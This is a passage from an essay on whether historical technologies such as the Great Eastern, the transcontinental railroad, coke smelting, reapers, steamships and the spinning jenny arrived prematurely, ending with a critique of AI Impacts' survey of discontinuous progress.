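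The much smaller jump of 11 or 13 years on the hyperbolic trend reveals little about the ship, because no ship could have scored more. The tonnage curve has the form

tonnage = (1 ÷ (c × year + d))^(1/3)

with c and d chosen to fit the data. A ship of the *Great Eastern*'s size was due roughly a month before the curve reaches infinity, and one a hundred times larger would also have been about 11 years early.

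Passenger ships make a better comparison than warships. The Great Ocean Liners' *The Evolution of Size* lists Brunel's *Great Western* of 1838 at 1,340 gross tons and his *Great Britain* of 1845 at 3,270. At that rate of growth, a ship of the *Great Eastern*'s 18,915 tons would be expected in about 1859, so Brunel was keeping to his own trend. But nobody else kept up that pace. A large liner of 1889 measured only 10,499 tons, and one of 1897 measured 14,349. On a line drawn from the *Great Britain* to the ship of 1897, the *Great Eastern* was about 47 years early. Nuño Sempere measured ships by length in *Discontinuous Progress* and got a similar jump of about 40 years. A jump of 40 to 50 years seems a fairer estimate than either 400 or 11, although it relies on knowing what happened afterwards.

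AI Impacts suggests that the *Great Eastern* came from some combination of new technology and poor business sense. Iron had recently made much larger hulls possible, while the longest wooden warships of the time, at about 335 feet, strained under their own length. Other builders had iron too, but they used it for ships only somewhat larger than before. The work may not have been entirely wasted, since one of the ship's two designers, John Scott Russell, may have influenced HMS *Warrior*, an iron warship of 1860 that was itself 77 years ahead of the exponential trend.

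### Height without much use

In the First World War, the German army shelled Paris from 75 miles away with the Paris Gun, which sent its shells about 25 miles up. Nothing man-made is known to have gone higher than about one mile before then, according to Grace. The gun fired a small payload, wore out its barrels quickly and could hit nothing smaller than a city. Its purpose was to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun had been possible for some time but that nobody had thought it worth having.

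These figures probably overstate the jump. Without air resistance, a shell fired at 45 degrees reaches a height equal to a quarter of its range, so any gun that could fire more than four miles at that angle would have beaten the one-mile record. Many guns of the war had a much longer range. Few people had a reason to measure altitude, which was only a by-product of range.

The Egyptian pyramids were an even larger jump. Over seven thousand years, the tallest structures had grown from five metres to thirteen. Then, in about 2650 BC, the Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 metres. At the earlier rate, that increase would have taken roughly 10,000 years if growth was exponential, or 40,000 if it was linear. Four more record-breaking pyramids followed within about a century, the last 146.5 metres tall. If it had been the same shape as Djoser's, it would have needed about 13 times as much stone.

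Nobody built anything taller than the Great Pyramid until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, nearly four thousand years later, or anything more than 20% taller until the Eiffel Tower in 1889. The waiting formula fails here, because even if the cost of height had fallen by only 0.5% a year, so long a wait would imply that the pyramid cost more than 100 million times what it was worth. A better explanation is that for most of that time no ruler wanted a taller building enough to pay for one.

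The pharaohs may have thought their tombs were worth the expense, and German commanders may have thought frightening Paris was worth wearing out a few gun barrels. If so, these projects were not premature for the people who ordered them. Most later builders and gunners wanted things that had little to do with height.

### Were American railways built ahead of demand?

Railways are a better test because most of their investors invested to make money. In 1939 the economist Joseph Schumpeter claimed that many lines in the American Midwest and West were built ahead of demand, with promoters relying on subsidies and financial manoeuvres until customers arrived. In 1965 Albert Fishlow tested this claim on Midwestern lines built before the Civil War. Duran describes Fishlow's method and results in *Was the first transcontinental railroad expected to be profitable?* (2010).

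The federal government had helped only two of the lines, and local aid in Indiana came to less than 4% of the funds. Investors who expected losses should have demanded subsidies or high interest rates. Western railways earned between 5.6% and 7.2% of their construction cost each year, close to what people considered reasonable, and several earned more at first than they did later. Lines that came too early should have lost money at first and earned more as the country filled up.

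Fishlow also found that the tracks first reached Ohio, which was already populous and rich, and then followed the farmers west. By the end of 1860, half of Wisconsin's track lay in Milwaukee and seven leading wheat counties, which made up a tenth of the state.

Fishlow concluded that the customers were already there when the lines were built, but that many had come because they expected a railway. Farmers settled where they thought the next line would go, hoping that land prices would rise. Each company could therefore wait until its own line was worth building, even though the railways as a whole created much of their own demand.

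One reviewer thought he had overlooked government aid to lines across the Appalachians. Another critic objected that he had no proper benchmark for profits, since investors might expect a new venture to earn more than an established one.

Atack, Bateman and colleagues (2009), in *Did Railroads Induce or Follow Economic Growth?*, used digital maps to return to the question. Of the 278 Midwestern counties they studied that had no railway in 1850, 195 gained one by 1860 and 83 did not. Population density grew only about 3% more in the first group, a difference that could easily be chance. But in the 1840s, before any of these counties had a line, density had more than doubled in the first group and grown by about 75% in the second. So the railways went to places where population was already growing quickly, as Fishlow had thought.

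The share of people living in towns did rise faster where railways came, by 3.7 percentage points, and Atack and colleagues credit railways with more than half of the region's urban growth in the 1850s. This finding is less secure because the same counties had pulled ahead by about five points in the 1840s without railways. The estimate holds up when they allow for earlier growth, farm output and access to water, but some other cause could still explain the faster urban growth in both decades.

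Early losses are weak evidence that a railway line was built too soon. Suppose a line costs 100, the interest rate is 5%, and the line would earn a profit of 3 in its first year, growing by 2% a year for ever. The present value of its profits is 3 ÷ (0.05 − 0.02) = 100, equal to its cost. Yet for more than 25 years it would earn less than the 5 a year needed to cover the interest. A patient owner with no rivals would wait those 25 years before building, but a company racing for the route would build at once.

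Knick Harley used similar reasoning in the 1980s to explain why railway building came in rushes. Duran reports that in Harley's model, a few companies near the frontier agree to wait, until one breaks the agreement and the others hurry to build before the best routes are gone. Railway building in Kansas did start slowly and then boom, although the boom came earlier than the model predicted.

### The Union Pacific as a "premature enterprise"

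Two companies built the first railway across the American West between 1863 and 1869. The Central Pacific built east from Sacramento, California, and the Union Pacific built west from Omaha, Nebraska. Both received land and cheap government loans. In a master's thesis published in 1960, Robert Fogel called the Union Pacific a "premature enterprise", meaning that private investors seeking only profit would not have undertaken it without help.

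Fogel estimated how likely investors had thought the Union Pacific was to fail by comparing the price its promoters expected for its bonds with the return on government bonds. If a safe bond sells for 100 and a risky one promising the same payments sells for 28, buyers who expect nothing back after a failure must put the chance of failure at 72%. Fogel's estimate for the Union Pacific was also 72%, and he thought the true figure might be higher.

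Fogel then calculated the railway's actual returns. Its private return, without the subsidies, rose from 4.2% in 1870 to 17.5% in 1879 and averaged 11.6%. The social return, which includes gains to other people, was 29.9%. He concluded that the railway was "premature by mistake", because investors had expected it to fail but it had paid well. He thought the government should have built the line itself and sold it once it was profitable.

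The gap between the two returns means the line could have been worth building for the country before it was worth building for a company. Later estimates of the total gains from railways are also very large. ITIF (2020) reports an estimate that American GDP in 1890 would have been 25% lower without them. But a large total doesn't show that any particular line was built at the right time.

Duran argues that the bond prices are poor evidence of what investors thought of the railway. Until March 1865 the companies could not legally sell bonds for track they had not yet built, and the Civil War had left little private capital in the market. Fogel thought confidence rose when engineers found an easy way over the Rocky Mountains, but that news was public by January 1867 and sales did not rise sharply until the second half of the year. The Central Pacific had known its own route over the mountains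 since 1862, and its bonds also began to sell in late 1867. The rise in sales looks more like a recovery in the bond market than a change in investors' opinion of either railway.

The profits are open to doubt too. The Union Pacific's promoters owned the construction company, the Crédit Mobilier, and paid it about $93.5 million for work that a congressional committee estimated had cost about $50 million. Much of the payment was in shares and bonds of uncertain value, so Fogel put the promoters' gain at $16 million at most. The same yearly profit would be nearly twice as high a rate of return on $50 million as on $93.5 million. The historian Richard White, in the notes to the Spatial History Project's *Railroaded*, considers the accounts too corrupt to support a firm conclusion. He thinks both companies could make money from regional traffic but not from transcontinental traffic. In another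 note, on a Stanford University site, he finds it hard to see what demand such railways were meeting in the 1860s and 1870s.

Lloyd Mercer, who repeated Fogel's exercise for other subsidised railways, found that both companies made profits from the start but took several years to earn the market rate of return. Over twenty years, they earned more than the same money would have earned elsewhere. As the worked example shows, a line can start this slowly and still have been worth its cost on the day it opened.

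### Evidence from before the outcome

A project that lost money was not necessarily premature. Even if a bigger ship succeeds forty years later, the first may have failed because of bad managers or bad luck. Success is no better a guide, since an unexpected boom can rescue a poor bet. Returns can also differ from what investors expected. The *Great Eastern* lost money for owners who had expected a fortune, and on Fogel's account the Union Pacific's investors did well despite expecting a loss.

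The solution to this problem is to use evidence that existed before anyone knew the result: engineers' surveys, cost estimates, and the traffic and prices on the alternatives already in use. *A Model of Formation of Profit Expectations of Theodore Judah* (Duran 2010) does this for the Pacific railway. After a mining rush began in Nevada in 1859, Judah, the engineer who promoted the Central Pacific, proposed building first from Sacramento to the mines and only then on to Omaha.

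Wagons were already carrying 43,800 tons a year over the mountains to the mines, at $120 a ton. Judah expected the first stage to cost $13.3 million. At a 9% discount rate, Duran calculates a surplus of $24.5 million in present value, and the stage would still have broken even with traffic and prices both 43% lower. He assumes that running costs would be less than 2% of revenue, which is hard to believe for a mountain railway. But even if they had been half of revenue, the surplus would have been about $7 million. Judah's cost estimate was also sound, since the work came to $14.1 million.

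The second stage, most of which the Union Pacific built, was much more marginal. Duran puts its cost at $57.2 million and its expected surplus at $7.8 million, assuming that trade with California and China would hold steady or grow to as much as double its 1860 level. The surplus disappears if construction costs 24% more, or if running costs reach about 38% of revenue. The promoters had assumed 50%, though they also expected far more revenue than Duran does. Without the mining traffic, the whole line would have lost about $3 million. By these estimates, a railway to the Pacific was premature before 1859. After that, the first stage clearly was not premature, but Fogel may still have been right that the second was.

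Duran (2013), in *The First U.S. Transcontinental Railroad*, concludes that private investors would have built both stages in peacetime. If so, the subsidies don't show that the line was premature, although Fishlow's method would count them as a sign that it was. Duran argues that the subsidies reduced the political risk, since North and South had fought over the railway in Congress for years. The difficulty of the work didn't necessarily rule out private funding either. The railway across Panama, finished in 1855, cost more than $170,000 a mile, over three times what promoters expected the Pacific line to cost, and investors paid for it through ordinary shares and bonds.

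The same approach could settle whether the *Great Eastern* was premature or just unlucky. The relevant evidence would be how many passengers sailed to Australia and the Far East in the early 1850s, what fares they paid, and what rival shipowners thought it would cost to fill a ship of that size.

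## Replacing an old method: coke iron, reapers, steamships and spinning jennies

When a new method does the same job as an old one, it is worth at most what it saves. Historians can often estimate that saving from surviving records of wages, fuel costs and machine prices, without guessing at what anyone hoped for. They can then compare the date when the new method would have broken even with the date when people actually switched.

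The cost a new method must beat depends on whether the producer already owns the old equipment. Suppose iron costs £6 a ton to make in an old type of furnace, £1 of it for the furnace and £5 for fuel, ore and labour. A newcomer should choose a new type as soon as it can make iron for less than £6, including the cost of building it. An owner of an old furnace can't get the £1 back by closing it, and should keep it going until the new method costs less than £5 altogether. If the cost of the new method falls by 1% a year, the owner should switch 18 years after a newcomer would first choose it. Slow replacement is therefore weak evidence that owners were slow to see an advantage.

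### Coke and charcoal

Smelting turns ore into pig iron. Founders cast pig iron into goods such as pots, and forges refine it into bar iron, which is tougher. In 1709, at Coalbrookdale in Shropshire, Abraham Darby began smelting with coke, a fuel made by baking coal. Most British ironmasters kept using charcoal for at least another four decades.

Historians used to think that the iron industry was running out of wood. *Production of the Iron Industry* points out that charcoal is renewable and that several historians, beginning with M. W. Flinn, have rejected this view. Hyde (1973), in *The adoption of coke-smelting by the British iron industry, 1709-1790*, compared the costs of smelting with charcoal and with coke, and concluded that charcoal remained cheaper for most ironmasters until about 1750. After that, charcoal became more expensive as demand for iron grew, while coke furnaces had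 become more efficient.

Coal was cheap near the mines, but coke had disadvantages. The Victorian ironmaster Lowthian Bell calculated that a ton of coke iron took 34% more heat to make than a ton of charcoal iron, partly because it produced more slag. Coke pig iron also contained more silicon, which made it harder to refine. Suppose charcoal pig iron costs £6 a ton and coke pig iron £5.50, but a forge must spend an extra £1 to refine the coke iron. A founder should then buy coke iron, but a forge should buy charcoal iron until coke iron becomes another 50p cheaper. Darby was a founder, so he could have had good reason to use coke long before it suited the forges.

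King (2011), in *The choice of fuel in the eighteenth-century iron industry*, went back to the Coalbrookdale accounts and confirmed Hyde's costs for pig iron but not for bar iron. The Coalbrookdale forge had high costs because it was small and inefficient, and forges had overcome any technical difficulties with coke iron before 1728. Yet according to Lumen Learning's *Changes to Iron Production*, forges hardly used coke iron until the mid-1750s, when Darby's son built new furnaces at Horsehay and Ketley.

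King attributes this gap of more than 25 years to the state of the market. Imports of Russian bar iron depressed the British industry in the 1730s, and new furnaces followed only after the Swedes raised their prices from 1747. Few people build furnaces in a depressed trade, so coke had to compete with the running costs of existing charcoal furnaces. When prices recovered and ironmasters wanted more capacity, coke had to beat only the full cost of a new charcoal furnace.

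Patents don't seem to have delayed adoption. The younger Darby's widow recalled in 1775 that he had refused to patent his way of making coke iron fit for forges, and that it soon spread. Hyde concluded in *Technological Change and the British Iron Industry, 1700-1870* (1977) that the rate of adoption followed the cost advantage rather than the availability of the technique. By his figures, the forges' suppliers switched at about break-even. If King is right about the forges, some suppliers could have switched earlier, but probably not the full 25 years earlier.

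Refining was a separate step, in which coal became cost-competitive with charcoal at a different time. Most bar iron still came from charcoal-fired forges in the early 1780s. King (2011), in *Iron in 1790*, describes a rapid change to coal-fired furnaces in the 1780s and 1790s, some 80 years after Darby first smelted with coke.

### How large a farm needed a reaper?

A reaper is a horse-drawn machine for cutting grain. Obed Hussey sold his first in 1833, and Cyrus McCormick demonstrated a rival machine soon afterwards. American farmers had bought only about 3,400 reapers by 1850, but they bought around 70,000 over the next eight years.

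In 1966 the economic historian Paul David explained the delay by the size of farms. A reaper costs about the same to own whether it cuts ten acres or fifty, but what it saves depends on the acreage. If a machine costs C and lasts n years, the owner loses C ÷ n a year in wear. The owner also loses interest at rate i on the money tied up, which averages about half the price over the machine's life. If the reaper saves L days of labour an acre and a day's harvest work costs w, it pays on a farm with more than

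S = C × (1/n + i/2) ÷ (L × w)

acres of grain. This is a threshold model of adoption, in which each buyer's circumstances determine whether the machine is worth its price. As the threshold falls, or as farms grow, more buyers cross it.

David assumed an interest rate of 6% and a reaper that lasted ten years and saved 0.273 days of labour an acre. Around 1850 a reaper cost as much as 97.6 days of harvest labour, which gives a threshold of 46.5 acres. By the mid-1850s wages had risen relative to the reaper's price, so it cost 73.8 days of labour and the threshold fell to 35 acres. Grain fields on midwestern farms were also growing. The typical farm was still a little below the threshold, but many more farms were now above it.

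In David's account, each farmer bought a reaper at about the point where it broke even, and sales rose suddenly because many farms were of similar size. Olmstead (1975), in *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870*, disputed both David's numbers and his picture of farming. He thought the thresholds were too low. For example, if a reaper lasted five years instead of ten and interest was 10%, the threshold around 1850 would be 89 acres. Jones (1977), in a comment under the same title, replied that Olmstead had overstated the effect of his adjustments.

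A higher threshold makes David's explanation harder to defend, because too few farms were large enough to account for the boom in sales. Olmstead's more important objection was that farmers could share a reaper. Neighbours could buy one together, or one farmer could buy it and cut other people's grain for a fee. Farmers already did this with threshing machines, which separate grain from straw. A thresher cost $500 to $1,000 and took nine men to run, so travelling crews went from farm to farm and charged about five cents a bushel.

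Sharing a reaper is harder than sharing a threshing machine because everyone's grain ripens at about the same time, while threshing can wait. But a reaper that cuts ten acres a day can cut 100 acres in ten days, enough for two farms at David's threshold or three or four smaller ones. By David's own figures, using a reaper on 100 acres would have saved 27 days of labour a year around 1850, and owning the machine cost the equivalent of fewer than 13 days.

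If sharing was easy, reapers were worth buying well before the boom, and something else must explain the delay. Olmstead's explanation was that the machines of the 1830s and 1840s were much worse than those of the 1850s. David's formula uses a single figure for the labour saved, so it doesn't account for the years when reapers often broke down or cut badly. If Olmstead is right, reapers became worth buying later than the formula implies.

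Olmstead and Rhode (1995), in *Beyond the Threshold*, later collected extensive data on buyers of early reapers. Surprisingly many had small farms, which is hard to reconcile with a threshold farm size for buying a reaper. Olmstead and Rhode concluded that local markets and cooperative arrangements for reaping had helped the machine spread quickly. Their findings also count against a rival model in which a family could plant only as much grain as its own members could harvest.

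David's formula remains useful if S means all the acres a machine cuts in a season, regardless of who owns the land. It then predicts that adoption depends on how easily neighbours can arrange to use one machine on several farms, as well as on wages and prices. The reaper probably spread somewhat after a group of cooperating farmers could have broken even on one. Many of the small farmers who bought one would probably not yet have broken even if they had used it only on their own land.

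### Steamships, one route at a time

Steamships replaced sailing ships on short routes decades before they did so on long ones. A steamer had to carry its fuel, and *Break-Even Distance between Sail and Steam, 1850-1890* explains that the coal took up room that could have held paying cargo. In a 1971 article, Knick Harley compared the costs of the two kinds of ship on voyages of different lengths.

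A simple version of the comparison shows why distance matters so much. Suppose a steamer can carry W tons of cargo and coal together and burns k tons of coal a mile. If it loads all its coal at the start, a voyage of x miles leaves room for W − kx tons of cargo. With coal at a price p and other costs of a per mile, carrying a ton of cargo one mile costs

(a + pk) ÷ (W − kx)

If a sailing ship does the same for s, the two are equally good at a distance of

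x = (W − (a + pk) ÷ s) ÷ k

For example, a steamship might have room for 3,000 tons, with coal at 50p a ton and other costs of 15p a mile, while a sailing ship costs £110 per million ton-miles.

| Coal burned per 100 miles | Longest route on which steam is cheaper |
|---|---|
| 30 tons | 900 miles |
| 20 tons | 3,600 miles |
| 15 tons | 6,400 miles |
| 10 tons | 11,800 miles |

Cutting coal use by a third makes the longest profitable route four times as long, because the ship buys less fuel and has more room for cargo. The prices in this example are invented, but real engines improved by about this much. Engineers learned to pass the same steam through two cylinders, and later three, and the coal needed for a given amount of power fell by more than half between the 1850s and the late 1880s.

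In practice, steam did replace sail on shorter routes first. In 1865 the longest route on which steam could compete for bulk cargo was the Mediterranean fruit trade, about 3,000 miles. Longer routes followed, and the full change took about 25 years for bulk cargo. The Suez Canal, which opened in 1869, helped steamships by shortening the voyage to India, and sailing ships could rarely use it.

Harley's estimates of steam's costs in the early 1870s rise more slowly with distance than the formula implies. Steam cost £100 per million ton-miles on a 1,000-mile voyage, £111 at 5,000 miles and £114 at 10,000. Ships could stop for coal on the way, so they didn't have to give up cargo space for a whole voyage's fuel. If sail cost the same per mile on both of the longer routes, a 3% fall in steam's costs would have been enough to extend its advantage from 5,000 miles to 10,000. Small errors in the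 cost figures could therefore shift the predicted date for a given route by years.

On long routes, sailing ships were the cheapest way to get coal to those stops, so steamships could not fully replace sail while they relied on it for fuel. *The Collier Problem* repeats an estimate that the P&O line needed 170 sailing colliers to supply 50 steamers.

Cost per ton-mile also leaves out speed. *From Sail to Steam* (2025), a study of ships arriving in Barcelona, finds that steam cut travel times by 61% to 70%, and by more in winter. If steam saves 30 days and interest is 5%, the owner of cargo worth £50 a ton saves about four shillings a ton in interest, over a third of what Harley's figures imply it cost to carry a ton 5,000 miles by steam. The owner of coal worth ten shillings a ton saves half a penny. Oddly, Barcelona's steamships brought in more raw materials, such as coal, firewood and wool,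 and less general cargo, though one would expect valuable goods to move to steam first.

Of these four cases, steamships best support the break-even model. Falling coal consumption alone explains the order in which many routes changed from sail to steam, and shipowners seem to have switched at about break-even on each. Because the routes varied in length, steam spread steadily as engines improved, instead of replacing sail all at once.

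### What a spinning jenny saved

In the mid-1760s James Hargreaves, an illiterate Lancashire weaver, built a machine that let one woman spin thread on a dozen spindles at once. The first spinning jennies had 12 spindles, and 24 soon became standard. Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, asked whether a woman who spun cotton at home would gain by buying one. He looked for the rate of return r at which the savings over the machine's life just repay its price:

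J = sum over years t = 1 to n of (w × ΔL − m) ÷ (1 + r)^t

ΔL = Y × D × (1 − 1/P)

Here J is the price of the jenny, w a day's wage, m the yearly cost of repairs and n the machine's life in years. ΔL is the number of days of work saved each year. It depends on Y, the days worked; D, the fraction of each day spent spinning; and P, how many times more yarn the jenny makes in an hour than a wheel.

In Allen's calculation, a typical spinner worked 250 days a year for 40% of each day, or the equivalent of 100 full days. A jenny that tripled her output would let her do the same work in 33 days, saving 67. In England, where a jenny cost 840 pence and a spinner earned 6¼ pence a day, the machine saved 417 pence of labour a year and cost 84 pence a year to repair. That is a return of 38% a year over ten years. In France, a jenny cost 2,800 sous and saved 320 a year after repairs, a return of 2.5%.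 For India, Allen estimated a loss of 5.2% a year, though he had to infer the price of a jenny there.

Other investments at the time paid about 15%. At that discount rate, an English jenny was worth twice its cost, and a French one was worth a little over half its cost. Consistent with this, Britain reportedly had 20,070 jennies in 1788. France had about 900 in 1790, nearly all in state-aided factories, although the government had obtained one in 1771 and encouraged people to use jennies.

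Allen's formula contains a threshold like David's. At a required return of 15%, a jenny paid for itself if it replaced at least 60 full days of hand spinning a year in England, or 140 in France. Allen puts the typical spinner at 100 days, so the jenny was worth buying in England but not in France.

### Would she have left it idle?

Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, objected that Allen's spinner buys an expensive machine and then uses it for only 33 days a year. If she kept working 100 days, she would make three times as much yarn, and the jenny would have been profitable in France too. Allen at first defended his assumption by suggesting that spinners worked only as long as they needed to reach a certain level of consumption. Later, in *Spinning their Wheels* (Allen 2018), he accepted that constant hours were more realistic but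 argued that spinning was only part of the job, because someone also had to clean the cotton, card it (comb the fibres straight) and wind the finished yarn.

Allen estimates that a pound of yarn took 2.07 days to make by hand, including one day of spinning. A jenny that triples the speed of spinning cuts the total to 1.4 days, so a woman who does every task herself makes only 48% more yarn. The table gives Gragnolati and colleagues' results for the first two cases and a rough calculation from Allen's figures for the others.

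| Assumption | Return in England | Return in France |
|---|---|---|
| Same output, fewer hours | 38% | 2.5% |
| Same hours, spinning only | 139% | 54% |
| Same hours, all tasks, 100 days a year | 22% | Loss |
| Same hours, all tasks, 207 days a year | 63% | 17% |

Allen's conclusion therefore holds if the woman works 100 days a year on all the tasks together. If she works 207 days, enough to make 100 pounds of yarn by hand, the jenny just passes the 15% test in France. In England the jenny is worth buying in every row of the table, so the English result is much safer than the French one.

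Making three times as much yarn is useful only if someone will buy it. *The Spinning Jenny and the Guillotine*, a separate working paper by Gragnolati and colleagues, argues that sales explain the difference between England and France better than wages do. England imported at least three times as much raw cotton per spinner as France in almost every year they could compare. They estimated that 51% of England's population could afford more than a respectable minimum, against 22% in France. A weak point is that their estimates assume spinners made up the same share of the population in both countries.

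### The dispute over spinners' wages

Allen used the jenny to support the larger claim that Britain industrialised first because its labour was unusually expensive. In *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* (2019), Humphries and Schneider collected records of spinners' earnings and found that pay was low. Allen replied that many of these women worked part-time, and that others were pupils in spinning schools or received charity because they could not support themselves. In his view, a good full-time spinner could make a pound of yarn a day and earn 8 pence.

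Humphries and Schneider, in *Losing the Thread*, answered with over 1,700 new observations and a different reading of Allen's evidence. Allen had used a source describing how a cloth was made in the 1760s. He divided the cost of spinning a pound of cotton, 9 pence, by a servant's daily wage and got 1.09 days of work per pound. Humphries and Schneider noted that in the same passage about one and a half spinners supply 12 pounds in 14 days, or 0.57 pounds each per day. They also cited Thomas Jefferson's records of enslaved women in Virginia, who spun about half a pound of cotton a day under close supervision.

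Their productivity figures look more realistic for cotton, but the dispute matters less for adoption than it seems, because the saving in Allen's formula depends on a woman's yearly earnings from spinning. A woman who works 100 full days at 8 pence a day earns 800 pence, as does one who works 250 days at 3.2 pence. If the jenny triples their output per hour, it saves both the same amount. On Allen's original assumptions, the jenny was worth buying for any English spinner who earned more than about 31 shillings a year.

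The wage evidence is a stronger objection to Allen's account of when the jenny was invented. Employers paid spinners by weight, so a shortage of spinners should have raised the rate per pound before Hargreaves began work on the jenny. Humphries and Schneider found no such rise around 1760. Allen had earlier reported that spinners' pay peaked at 12 pence a day in the early 1770s, but he left that figure out of his reply.

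Allen dates the sharp rise in the profitability of spinning machines to the late seventeenth century. If so, a jenny would have been worth having for more than half a century before anyone built a successful one. The jenny needed no new science, and a French official who saw one in 1777 was astonished that nobody in France had guessed how to do it. Allen estimates that it cost at most £500 to develop, though nobody could have known that beforehand, and two earlier inventors had reportedly spent over £50,000 on a different machine without success.

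The jenny therefore looks like a late discovery followed by quick adoption. At English wages and a 15% return, it cut the cost of spinning a pound of cotton from 6¼ pence to about 4½ pence if used 33 days a year, and to about 3 pence if used 100 days. That is a large reduction for a craft that had relied on the spinning wheel for centuries.

### Delays that remain after counting the costs

Some apparent delays in adoption disappear when historians make the right comparison. In *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture*, Olmstead and Rhode treated the move from horses to tractors as a decision about replacing equipment, and found that farmers made it far sooner than most people had thought. Many farms kept both for years because early tractors could not do every job, so counting the remaining horses would make those farmers look slower to adopt tractors than they were.

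Expensive or unavailable credit can delay the adoption of a new machine. An English jenny cost 134 days' full-time wages and a French one 311. A spinner who could borrow only at 40% would lose money on a jenny that returned 38%, and many spinners may not have been able to borrow at all. Spinners in Normandy also usually bought their own raw cotton, while in Lancashire merchants supplied it. A French spinner who wanted to keep a jenny in full use would therefore have needed money for the extra cotton as well as the machine.

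Buyers also need to know what a machine will do for them. A farmer in 1840 could not easily tell whether next year's reaper would work better than this year's, and a jenny bought for the home in 1775 was obsolete within ten years because workshops had installed much larger ones. Either buyer might reasonably have waited, as with any improving technology. Skills also took time to spread, and the French government tried to speed this up by bringing in English manufacturers.

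People who stood to lose from a new method sometimes resisted it violently. Neighbours broke into Hargreaves's house and destroyed his jenny. A mob later wrecked more jennies at his new premises, and he left Lancashire for Nottingham. The attacks delayed him but did not stop the jenny from spreading, and spinners rioted again when workshops installed larger machines.

None of these studies measures how many years of delay each obstacle added. A long delay, like a late discovery, produces a large jump only if costs are falling quickly.

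## How often trends jump, and how the pace changes afterwards

Individual cases can't show how often jumps happen. The best evidence on that comes from AI Impacts, whose researchers measured progress in 21 areas of technology between 2015 and 2020. They followed 38 trends. (Grace's write-up gives the number as 37 in one place and 38 in another, but its percentages fit 38.)

To find jumps, AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. The researchers pursued the cases for which they could find data and left about fifty aside. A list built this way probably contains more jumps than technology in general, so they treat their results as a loose upper bound on how often trends jump.

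For each new record, a researcher judged whether the trend so far looked linear or exponential, and chose where the trend started. The past rate is the average rate of progress between the first and last points of that stretch, so the points in between don't affect it. If progress suddenly sped up, AI Impacts usually kept the old rate for two records in a row before accepting that a new trend had begun.

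Ten events were robust jumps of more than a century: the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the two Atlantic cables, the first non-stop Atlantic flight, the Paris Gun, the George Washington Bridge, the atomic bomb, the first intercontinental missile and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Five more were robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years: HMS *Warrior*, the Eiffel Tower, a 1956 airspeed record, pellets shot into space in 1957 and the Burj Khalifa. Another 48 events were at least ten years ahead of the researchers' best guess, but the earlier records were too short or irregular for this to be very surprising.

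About a third of the trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump, and 53% had a jump of some kind. Large, robust jumps made up only 1.4% of new data points but accounted for about 14% of a trend's total progress on average. Most progress came from something else, even though the collection was chosen for its jumps. Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

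### Features jump more often, but value is almost untested

If people start projects at about break-even, value for money should jump less often than features such as size and speed. The survey seems to support this. AI Impacts sorted its trends by what they measure:

| Kind of trend | Number of trends | Share with any jump | Jumps per trend | Large jumps per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products | 16 | 81% | 4.6 | 2.0 |
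| Technical features | 8 | 50% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Performance of products | 6 | 33% | 0.3 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 13% | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Trends in product features, such as the height of buildings, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. Some of the gap comes from counting the same event several times. The Pyramid of Djoser, for instance, appears in three overlapping trends for the height of structures. Counting each event only once still leaves a large gap, with 48 events among the 16 product features (3 per trend) and 15 among the other 22 trends (0.7 per trend).

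However, the difference is between features and all other trends, only three of which measured value, according to a note to Grace's post. None of the three had a jump, but Grace warns that value was especially hard to measure, so the researchers could easily have missed one. Of the other 19 non-feature trends, 7 had a jump. If value metrics jumped just as often, there would be about a one in four chance that none of the three had a jump.

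The value metrics that AI Impacts did examine are also doubtful. The price of books fell sharply after the invention of printing, but it had fallen about as sharply not long before, apparently when paper replaced parchment. There are too few earlier prices to tell whether the second fall broke the trend. For explosives, whether the trend broke depends on whether the cost of the bomb factories is included.

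Penicillin shows how a jump in value might escape notice. Grace found that penicillin was not much more effective against syphilis than the previous drug, as long as patients completed the treatment, but it was far less unpleasant to take. Measuring the total burden on the patient would capture this benefit, while measuring effectiveness alone would not, but the researchers found no data on total burden. They did find that treatment had already been improving very quickly, with doctors still using mercury shortly before the earlier drug arrived.

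The George Washington Bridge raises the same difficulty. It opened in 1931 with a main span of 3,501 feet, when the previous record was 1,850 feet. It connects New York City with New Jersey and was the world's busiest road bridge in 2016, so the crossing was probably unusually valuable. If the bridge was also unusually expensive, it fits the break-even model well. But its engineer relied on a new theory that the weight of a long deck helps to hold it steady, and he built a much thinner deck than usual, without the customary stiffening. That presumably saved steel, so value for money may have jumped too, though the survey recorded only the length of the span.

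There is better support for the more modest claim that progress is smoother in metrics closer to what people want. The six measures of product performance had two jumps between them, neither large. One likely reason is that overall performance depends on many parts. If ten parts contribute equally to a total, doubling the contribution of one raises the total by only 10%. If every part has to work well, improving one helps only until another limits the whole. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses both arguments, and cites the survey, to conclude that large jumps are rare where people are trying hard to improve something. The survey supports this conclusion less strongly than the arguments do, because the researchers did not systematically test whether more effort goes with fewer jumps.

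### How much depends on the researcher's choices

Only 20 of the survey's 88 jumps were robust. The other 68 include Columbus's second voyage, which counts as a jump of 1,465 years in each of the three trends for speed across the Atlantic. The trend before that voyage consists of one crossing from around the year 1000 and Columbus's first voyage, when he didn't know the way. Another 19 of the 68 come from the size of British warships, and all of them disappear if the trend is a hyperbola.

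The choice of curve also affects the robust jumps. AI Impacts measured the bridge against a straight line and got 132 years, but an exponential through the same two points gives 54. Using an exponential also reduces the jump for the Paris Gun from 227 years to about 60, for the second Atlantic cable from 1,335 to about 12, and for the 1987 superconductor from 140 to about 33. The jump for the intercontinental missile drops from about 500 years to 30, or to 80 with a trend that starts in 1919. So five of the ten largest events would no longer count as large, though each would still pass the ten-year threshold. A straight line may well be the better choice in some of these cases, but it is hard to tell with so few earlier points.

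The Paris Gun entry also contains an error. Grace gives the previous altitude record as about one mile, but the table published by AI Impacts lists a balloon at 7,280 metres, or four and a half miles, in 1804, and the calculation behind the 227-year figure starts from 17 kilometres in 1914. The gun therefore multiplied the record by about 2.5, not by 25. Grace expected mistakes like this. She thought more careful work might change one or two of the ten entries on the list, but she would be surprised if it changed more than three.

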